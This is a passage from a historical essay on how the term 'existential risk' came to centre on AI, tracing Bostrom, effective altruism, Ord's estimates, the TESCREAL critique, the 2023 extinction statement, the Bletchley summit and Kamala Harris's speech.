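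None of the five questioned Musk's motives. Fei-Fei Li, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, came closest to objecting to Musk himself, since she wanted people from all walks of life to have a say in developing the technology. Raja Chatila, who chaired an engineers' initiative on AI ethics, blamed the pursuit of economic growth. He used the phrase for dangers other than AI, calling for attention to environmental and social problems to avoid "the existential risks we've already created without the help of AI".

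The distance of human-level AI was a weak reason to dismiss the warning. If it was 50 years away, people had time to prepare, but the risk was not necessarily small, and progress could be faster than expected. Experts also disagreed about the date. Pueyo cites a survey from 2012–13 in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, decades earlier than most of Walsh's respondents expected. The objection that talk of extinction drew attention away from other harms did not depend on a date, but it needed evidence, and Etzioni offered none in his short reply.

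Five people chosen by a magazine do not represent a field. In its own history, CSER says it helped organise a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter in which thousands of research leaders supported research into safe and beneficial AI. A researcher could support that work without thinking extinction likely.

### How often people used the phrase

Nobody seems to have published a good year-by-year count of "existential risk" in newspapers, books or scholarly papers for this period. The closest is Nerlich's search of Nexis, a news database, for articles that contained the phrase and also mentioned AI. On 8 June 2023 she found over 2,000 English-language items published since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The first in a British newspaper appeared in 2007. Nerlich saw a rise from around 2017, though her graph's caption dates the sudden upturn to after 2018.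 She did not adjust for the number of articles in the database, and the search would have missed every report that said only "existential threat".

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) counted scholarly documents on "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" together, using the OpenAlex database. The total grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but it does not show how the use of each phrase changed. They also warned that searching for "existential risk" returned irrelevant papers, including some about the danger an illness poses to one person.

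*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) tracked related ideas in The New York Times from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz paid three people to label the hopes and fears in each of more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. This finding rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and one person's label was enough to count as a mention. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

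Through 2015, the year after Musk's MIT speech, AI was practically absent from articles in three American newspapers that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic", according to a count published in The Conversation. This fits the later rise that Nerlich found. The Cambridge launch and Musk's first warning made headlines, but "existential risk" probably did not become common in the news until several years later.

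## Effective altruism, and critics who point to the term's origins

In 2002 Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) backed it with a calculation. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, took up the argument and brought funding. Some critics think the argument's roots in transhumanism and utilitarianism discredit the term, or at least the way people use it.

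### What delay costs and what extinction costs

The paper starts with an argument that seems to favour settling space quickly. Stars are burning where nobody lives, and an advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with good lives, so every moment of delay wastes lives that might have existed.

Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying colonization of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He assumed that machinery built with advanced molecular nanotechnology could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second around each star. Simulating a human brain would take about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so one star could run 10<sup>25</sup> minds and the whole supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay would mean 10<sup>38</sup> fewer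 lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> fewer for every second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans and no simulated ones, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should focus on making technology safe rather than speeding it up, and he reduced their task to "Minimize existential risk!" What people do now might delay the settlement of space by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would last a billion years, a one per cent chance of losing all of it is as bad as certainly losing ten million years. Cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years.

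The phrase "astronomical waste" has also changed meaning since then. Bostrom used it for the loss from expanding into space late. According to EA Forum's *astronomical waste*, an entry on the movement's discussion site, people who use it in arguments about the far future usually mean the loss from never expanding.

The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that their value adds up, and that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. It also requires people to rank actions by expected value even when the chance of success is tiny, and to have some idea which actions reduce the risk. Karnofsky doubted that the Singularity Institute met this last condition.

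The argument can work with weaker versions of some of these premises. Bostrom pointed out that a reader could value friendship, character or beauty instead of pleasure and still reach the same conclusion. He also said that the argument could hold under some discounting of the future. It fails under the constant yearly discount that economists often use. At 1 per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than 10<sup>−43</sup> of a life today, so even 10<sup>38</sup> such lives would count for less than one life today.

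The argument depends most on its premise about people who never exist. Bostrom also considered readers who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, which makes existential risk very important but not overwhelmingly so. The stakes are higher if some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of that below about 1 per cent. But then speed matters too, because people are dying of old age while they wait. So although the paper argues for caution, it also gives anyone who rejects its main moral premise a reason to hurry.

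### The institute and the movement

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Its first donor, James Martin, provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's longest-serving members, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they did some of their work mainly to pay the bills. The institute's first large project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. Eric Drexler joined the institute in 2011.

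Toby Ord, who also worked there, helped to start effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued that people have as much duty to help someone 10,000 miles away as someone drowning in front of them. Ord decided to give away much of his income, and co-founded Giving What We Can for others who wanted to do the same. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) describes how the movement began with global poverty and later added farm animals and the far future. Longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, extends Singer's argument from people who are far away to people who will live far in the future. Nick Beckstead, who had defended existential-risk charities against Karnofsky in 2010, developed the case for longtermism in his doctoral thesis. He, Singer and Matt Wage later wrote that "the worst thing about human extinction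 is that there would be no future generations".

Effective altruists compare causes by asking how important a problem is, how much anyone can do about it, and how few people are already working on it. Beard and Torres think this led many of them to work on AI, whether or not they considered it the most likely cause of catastrophe. Far more people were already working on nuclear security and climate change, so an extra researcher or dollar would do more good in AI safety. This is another reason the term came to be mainly about AI, since a group that looks for neglected problems will talk most about dangers that others ignore.

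Sandberg reports that the institute received roughly £4 million from the Martin School, the insurer Amlin and private donors up to 2016. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from a donation that was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The institute grew to about 40 staff.

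Effective altruists adopted the term rather than co-opting it. They kept Bostrom's meaning and shared his goals, and he worked alongside some of them. According to Sandberg, the movement learned about existential risk from the institute, and the institute learned from the movement to choose research topics based on where its work would make the most difference.

### *The Precipice*

Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, just as the pandemic was closing offices. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. His main estimates were:

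| Cause | Chance in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord therefore thought AI about as dangerous as everything else combined. In 2002 Bostrom had ranked it fourth among the causes of extinction. Ord's figures are personal judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that his figure for AI relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, whose answers may provide little evidence about whether AI is an existential risk.

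Cremer and Kemp also complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although the estimate also covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. People who know the subject well do this too. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay defending effective altruists and longtermists, describes Ord's climate estimate as the chance that climate change "causes human extinction".

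The book depends much less on transhumanism than the 2002 paper does. Ord gives several reasons for caring about the future that readers with no interest in posthumanity could accept. He argues, for example, that people owe something to the generations who built what they inherited, and that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and decide what to do with its potential later, during a "Long Reflection". The approach worked with politicians. Sandberg notes that Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General and that a British prime minister quoted his book at the General Assembly.

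*The Precipice* still contains transhumanist ideas. Cremer and Kemp point to its last chapter, which describes humanity's potential largely as spreading through space and going beyond present human limits. A reader could skip that chapter and accept the rest of the book, but would find it harder to set posthumanity aside in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. They date the transhumanist wave from Bostrom's 2002 paper and the effective altruist wave from about 2009. The latest wave began when people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy joined the field. These researchers ask less about what might kill everyone and more about what makes societies vulnerable, since a fairly small shock can bring down a fragile system. They also tend to be less interested in maximising future value.

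One critic, the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, distinguished "sexy" from "unsexy" risks. Sexy risks, such as an AI takeover or an asteroid, arrive suddenly and fall neatly within one discipline. Unsexy ones, such as soil erosion, build up slowly through ordinary behaviour. Kuhlemann thought extinction would be bad because of what it would do to the people who went through it, and that researchers in the field neglected slow disasters because they focused on lost future value instead.

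The term's meaning broadened again in this wave. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Adrian Currie, who describes an existential risk as basically a threat to something's existence. This definition came from inside the field and is close to the old political sense of "existential threat". Other researchers switched to "global catastrophic risk", which some define as the risk that at least a tenth of humanity will die. A war that killed that many people would qualify even if the survivors rebuilt.

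Beard and Torres took part in the history they describe, which may have biased their account. They call themselves researchers in the field, and Torres later became one of its fiercest critics. An author who prefers the newest approach may be tempted to make the older ones look more uniform than they were. Beard and Torres guard against this by saying that the waves overlap and that many researchers moved between them without noticing a major change in their own views. They also thought that, at the time of writing, most or nearly most researchers in the field were still longtermist effective altruists.

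### Whose values are in the definition

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp also wrote as insiders. Cremer was at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they first set out their criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the most total well-being. They argue that the best-known definitions of existential risk incorporate all three.

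One of their examples is a world where people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years but make no major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, that is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people would find this absurd. A defender could say extinction is still worse, since outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. But maxipok is based only on how likely an existential disaster is, so anyone who followed it strictly would work just as hard to prevent either outcome.

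The critics also have some evidence about how common these values are. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of views that includes utilitarianism. Total utilitarians are therefore a minority among philosophers, but so are supporters of every other moral theory. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were male, and their median age was in the early thirties. That survey covered only one organisation, and neither survey measured what the public thinks of transhumanism or the far future. Cremer and Kemp ask for more research on public views.

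Cremer and Kemp also criticize Ord's wording, although it leaves "potential" open. They ask how anyone can know which risks threaten humanity's potential before people have settled, during the Long Reflection, what that potential is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but someone who values freedom or equality above technology might not. Cremer and Kemp think a vague definition can be worse than Bostrom's in one respect, because its values are harder for readers to see and reject.

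Ord can reply that nearly everyone would agree about some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, and that humanity can start by preventing those. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction but doubt that agreement goes much further. They therefore propose studying four questions separately: whether extinction would be bad, what kinds of society are good, how likely global catastrophes are, and how likely extinction is. Researchers could then study the last two without first settling the others. This division seems sensible, though it gives up the main advantage of Bostrom's category, which put a permanent dictatorship and extinction on the same list.

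Cremer and Kemp's most practical worry is that a field with unusual values may recommend dangerous remedies. Bostrom had argued in 2019 that some future technologies might be so destructive that only extreme surveillance and policing could prevent disaster. They point out that an authoritarian state could co-opt such a system. They also criticise Ord for calling AI the greatest danger and then recommending research on making advanced AI safe, when governments could delay or stop its development. They suspect that he either thought the technology inevitable or wanted its benefits.

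AI also shows that values only loosely determine policies. MIRI shares much of Ord's background and by 2024 was campaigning for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI. The values that Cremer and Kemp describe do not require building AI soon. If the argument in "Astronomical Waste" is right, a century's delay loses almost nothing compared with what a small reduction in risk gains.

The critics are more convincing when they say that the field has favoured dangers that nobody can rule out over dangers with better evidence. They write that a researcher who looks for the one hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They made this criticism partly because nobody had yet built the kind of AI in question. AI has advanced a great deal since, so this part of the criticism is weaker now.

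### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more sweeping accusation in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* about the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They argue that so many people treat this as an obvious goal because of a group of movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space, singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and the rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of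 articles about eugenics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, explains how Gebru and Torres connect AI to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Transhumanism first developed among such eugenicists. From the 1990s, new biotechnology seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics. They say that all seven movements descend from transhumanism or are closely connected to it, have many members in common, and share a hope of utopia and a fear of apocalypse. They also find the old discriminatory attitudes in the movements, including a preoccupation with IQ, and list billionaires who have accepted some of these ideas and funded them.

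Bostrom's 2002 paper gives the critics some support. It listed "dysgenic" pressures as a possible route to existential disaster, though he thought this unlikely. The social connections are also real. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded AI company DeepMind, speaking at the institute's conference in January 2011. Musk read *Superintelligence* and then helped to found OpenAI.

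The claim that these movements drive the race goes much further. AI researchers were trying to build machines with general intelligence in the 1950s, decades before the Extropians or effective altruists existed, and companies also have commercial reasons to want a machine that can do most jobs. Jaiswal notes that Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone working on AGI holds these views. They have shown that people with these ideas helped to start and fund some leading companies. To show that the race would not have happened without these movements, they would need to compare the movements' motives with the older research goal and the commercial motives.

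Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on eugenics, in an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against what it is supposed to do, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead. Someone who fears extinction could agree with this, since the difficulty of testing a very general AI is one reason to fear it.

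If Gebru and Torres are right about the history, the heads of AI companies inherited "existential risk", rather than co-opted it, from a movement that had wanted from the start both to build superintelligence and to warn about it, as Yudkowsky did in 2001. Gebru and Torres say the word the companies have co-opted is "safety". According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, people who want to build AGI talk about safety and benefiting humanity "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised groups.

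### How far the origins matter

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Even if every early writer on existential risk had been a eugenicist, an AI might still be able to kill everyone. Critics of the field have granted this. Beard and Torres say the early researchers' unpopular values do not necessarily undermine the truth of their claims, and Cremer and Kemp say the number of people who hold a view is no evidence of whether it is right.

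The term's origin can still be a reason to check the research. A small group with similar tastes decided which dangers to study first, and Bostrom's original list put the shutdown of a simulated universe above engineered diseases. Anyone who suspects that these tastes influenced estimates of the risk from AI can examine the arguments and evidence behind them, but the suspicion alone doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

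People also don't need to be utilitarians to think that extinction would be terrible. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it might cause, not because it would prevent future lives. Even without counting future lives, a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. That would justify a great deal of effort to prevent extinction, though not the unlimited priority that follows from "Astronomical Waste".

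Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think that AI might cause extinction within 30 years worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan's own example shows that this goes too far. Brennan says that if climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, most people should perhaps give it somewhat more priority, but a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. So two people could agree on the probability and still want very different policies. The philosophy matters less as the probability rises, because a one in ten chance of extinction is alarming on almost any view.

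Brennan finds "TESCREAL" useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders, and compares it to "liberal democracy", which describes assumptions that both Republicans and Democrats share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives, yet both believe that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects when Torres treats people who hold one TESCREAL belief as though they held them all. Some effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman or settling space.

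Many people who worry about AI have no connection to these movements. Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, and his warning did not depend on longtermism. Even Torres, who rejects the whole TESCREAL bundle, evidently wants AI stopped because of what it might do to humanity. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that a global catastrophe is almost certain sooner or later if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, and reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

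The sociologist Steve Fuller has made the opposite complaint, that the concept of existential risk is not transhumanist enough. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Fuller and Veronika Lipińska argued that people should accept considerable risks to transform humanity. From that point of view, making it the first priority to avoid disaster will seem too protective of the species as it is. The complaint is hardly fair to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which counts permanent failure to become posthuman as a disaster. It applies better to Ord, and better still to the Cambridge fundraising page that mentioned only the survival of the species. Critics disagree about whether the concept is too transhumanist or not transhumanist enough partly because they are looking at different definitions.

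### FTX and an old email

Two scandals then gave people more reason to distrust the movement and the term's inventor. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, and FTX's charitable Future Fund, led by Beckstead, paid for work on AI and other long-term dangers. The fund's staff resigned in November 2022 and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

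Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement has some members who do evil things. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks effective altruism recommends fraud, but it doesn't address the field's dependence on a few very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp point out that these donors often hold advisory positions too.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the mid-1990s. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He apologised and said that the email did not represent his views. He had announced his paper on existential risks on the same list in 2001, so critics who connected the term with eugenics now had direct evidence about the man who defined it. The email is evidence about Bostrom, and perhaps about what people tolerated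 on that list, but not about the probability of extinction.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, but according to Sandberg its problems began well before either scandal. He says that the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds from 2020, and that many of its researchers then left. He blames the faculty's bureaucracy, and recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account. Sandberg is loyal to the institute, but his account is more believable because he admits that the institute neglected university politics and that his history is not unbiased. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Both scandals were public by then and may have made the institute harder to defend.

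It is harder to find evidence that the scandals damaged the wider field. Effective altruism lost a major donor and some of its reputation. Jehn and colleagues found that the number of scholarly documents was still high in 2023, although researchers must have begun much of that work before FTX collapsed. Citation counts and grants would not show how many people stopped taking the subject seriously. A survey of the same people before and after the scandals would be much better evidence.

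## The 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

The idea of existential risk from AI reached heads of government despite the scandals around effective altruism. Within a year of FTX's collapse, the British prime minister had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the American vice-president had given a speech in London about other threats that could be called "existential". Two open letters preceded both events, and neither used the phrase "existential risk" in its main text.

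### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers, published the earlier of the two, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

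"Pause Giant AI Experiments" described the danger in four questions. One was about propaganda and another was about the loss of jobs. The other two were whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk "loss of control of our civilization". A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died.

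The word "existential" appears only in the notes, in the titles of cited works. The notes also cite "X-risk Analysis for AI Research", a 2022 paper that Dan Hendrycks co-wrote, and a paper by Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of language models. The organisers were apparently trying to appeal both to people who feared superintelligence and to people worried about harms AI was already causing.

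Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, and the number of signatures eventually passed 31,000. But Roose (2023) pointed out in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few signers came from the leading AI laboratories. This is unsurprising, since the letter asked those laboratories to stop some of their most important work.

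*Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), published in New Scientist that April, described a recent White House press conference at which the press secretary could not help laughing when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

### The one-sentence statement

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, had worried about superintelligence for about a decade. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, that researchers feared discussing it would harm their careers, and that he "initiated" the 2023 statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* says the centre, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, wrote the statement. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed the statement and the centre drafted it, but they leave open who chose the words.

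The centre released the 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. In it, the signers declare that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The statement contains no proposal for a law, a pause or a research programme.

More than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The third winner of that award, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had.

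The climate scientist Alan Robock, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang and several Chinese academics also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Musk's absence from the list of signatories surprised some readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the effective altruists' forum. They guessed that the organisers might not have asked him because he was controversial.

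Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was so short because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular dangers or remedies. He said that a menu of 30 policies "dilutes the message".

In the preface, the centre wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took these risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it too. A researcher who privately fears extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, and the colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. A public list of names shows them that others share their fear. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

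### Why the statement refers to extinction

The organisers explained why the statement was short, but not why they chose "risk of extinction" over "existential risk". They knew the other term, since Hendrycks had used "X-risk" in the title of his 2022 paper, and the announcement to effective altruists included the hope that the statement would bring "AI x-risk further into the overton window", meaning the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. They used the abbreviation with insiders but chose a plainer word for the public. The most likely reason is the one Cotton-Barratt and Ord had given in 2015, that everyone understands "extinction". Krueger's habits may also have mattered, since he had written about "AI extinction" the month before.

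The word "extinction" also made it possible for people who had never accepted longtermism to sign, because killing everyone alive today is terrible on almost any moral view. Signers did not need a view about posthumans or the value of people who might live millions of years from now. The wording also clearly covered Torres's odd case of an AI that kills every human and then flourishes across the galaxy.

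But the statement left out every disaster that people would survive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and an 8 per cent chance that an AI, or a small group controlling one, will rule everyone else for ever. For that person the existential risk from AI is 10 per cent, and the statement covers only a fifth of it. Hendrycks mentioned "disempowerment" in the press release, but he listed it among immediate risks such as misinformation, apart from the threat to human existence. Bostrom would have put permanent disempowerment in the same category as extinction.

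The statement used the plain word "extinction", but it could still be read in two ways. Two days after it came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had thought he was agreeing that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk worth taking seriously but not worth panicking about. In a talk that April, he had listed AI with synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and molecular nanotechnology as dangerous technologies. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

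Schneier's reading is understandable, because humanity would probably survive most pandemics and nuclear wars. Ord had rated nuclear war and natural pandemics as far less likely than AI to cause existential catastrophe. The statement's word "alongside" could mean that AI deserves as much effort as those dangers, or that all three might cause human extinction. Schneier's mistake doesn't show that many other signers made it, but it does mean that the list of names can't be used to count the people who thought AI might cause extinction.

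The organisers left climate change out of the statement, and several commenters on the forum approved. One feared that comparing AI risk to climate change would provoke the American left, who might think the signers cared too little about the climate, and the American right, who might conclude that AI risk was just as fake. Another thought many people would refuse to rank the two together.

News organisations put "extinction" in their headlines, but Roose reverted to "an existential threat to humanity" in his opening sentence. Supporters thought the statement had achieved its purpose. One signatory, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Statement on AI Extinction*, called it the most important statement on AI risk to date and reported showing the text and selected names to officials and business leaders in almost every talk. Critics objected that the statement drew attention away from present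 harms and that the company heads had commercial motives for signing.

### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

Six days before the statement came out, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The government did not say what was under threat or who had raised the subject. It may have been one of the executives, since all three signed the extinction statement within a week, or it may have been Sunak.

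Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety reported this in its newsletter, where it also contrasted the laughter at the White House with a new American research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. The newsletter came out only a week after the statement, so officials had presumably written the plan earlier. The plan is therefore better evidence that officials in Washington were already using the technical phrase than that the statement had changed anyone's mind there.

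Sunak's summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). It concentrates on "frontier" AI, which mainly means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones then available. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, but did not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

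"Catastrophic" is a much easier word to agree to. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for a month could be catastrophic, but the country would recover, so a government could endorse the declaration without any opinion about the end of humanity. That may be why the word suited 28 countries, though the British government gave no reason for the choice. The Center for AI Safety had built its coalition by naming one specific danger and no remedy, whereas the governments at Bletchley were vague about the worst danger and agreed on modest measures, such as shared research and further summits.

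One part of the original idea, the concern about losing control, survived. The declaration mentions unintended problems of "control relating to alignment with human intent". The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists a potential loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all". The extinction statement had left out any loss of control that people would survive. But neither Bletchley document requires the loss to be permanent, so both would also cover an AI system that briefly escaped its operators' control.

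The summary also records a disagreement about priorities. Some participants suggested AI's wider effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Many thought governments should deal with current harms and frontier risks at the same time.

### Kamala Harris's four questions

On the first day of the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She first said that AI might enable cyberattacks on a new scale or help someone make biological weapons, and that people often called these "existential threats" because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples and asked whether each was not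 existential for the people it affected.

Bostrom's 2002 grid helps explain what she was doing. It sorts risks by how many people are in danger and how badly each would be harmed.

| Harris's example | Existential for whom | Place in Bostrom's grid |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty algorithm removes an older man from his healthcare plan | The patient | Personal, and terminal if he dies for lack of treatment |
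| An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes | The woman | Personal, and terminal only if it ruins or ends her life |
| Biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison | His family | Personal for the father, and terminal if he never gets out |
| False information makes it impossible to tell fact from fiction | Democracy | Local or global, and terminal if the damage is irreversible |

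Harris in effect kept Bostrom's standard of severity, at least for the worst versions of her examples, but dropped his requirement about scale. Only her last example could become an existential risk in his sense, and only if it permanently and drastically damaged humanity's prospects.

Harris had planned the contrast. LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to limit risk* (2023), published more than four hours before she spoke, reported that she would stress everyday risks as well as the "existential threats". "To define AI safety", she told the audience, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

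Given the older, looser sense of "existential threat", it is fair to ask whose existence is at stake. A patient who dies because an algorithm cancelled his treatment has lost everything, even if the species survives. Governments are responsible for people like him now, and they know that such harms are happening. If "AI safety" covered only dangers to the whole species, officials could call a system safe while it ruined the lives of the people it was used on. Harris called the larger dangers profound "without question" and wanted governments to manage both kinds.

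This is a convincing case for a broader safety policy, but a less convincing one for broadening the meaning of "existential". If the word covers both the death of one patient and the death of everyone, people who want to distinguish the two will need another word. "Feel existential" also makes the test depend on the victim's experience, although a person can feel ruined and recover, or be in mortal danger without knowing it.

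Harris was already using "existential" loosely when she described the larger threats. She spoke of biological weapons that could endanger "the lives of millions", but a million people are only about one in every 8,000 alive. She also left out Krueger's main concern, the possibility that nobody would be able to control the AI itself.

Harris's speech comes closer to co-option, as defined here, than Musk's warnings did. She referred to the established use of "existential" and then used its urgency to put harms to individuals on the agenda, which had not been Bostrom's purpose. But "existential threat" had never been exclusive to Bostrom and his colleagues, and some people who feared extinction shared part of her purpose. In June the Center for AI Safety had written that bias and misinformation also needed attention, and had supported several proposals from AI ethics groups. Someone who strictly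 followed Bostrom's maxipok rule would have been less willing to divide resources this way.

Harris's policies matched her definition. She announced an American AI Safety Institute to test models and a programme for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals. Ten philanthropies had also committed $200 million to aims that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. The Bletchley Declaration also covered fairness, privacy and bias, so she was not at odds with the summit. When Sunak received her at Downing Street that day, he called the speech "incredibly significant" (Harris and Sunak, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*), though as her host he would probably have been polite about it anyway.

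### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

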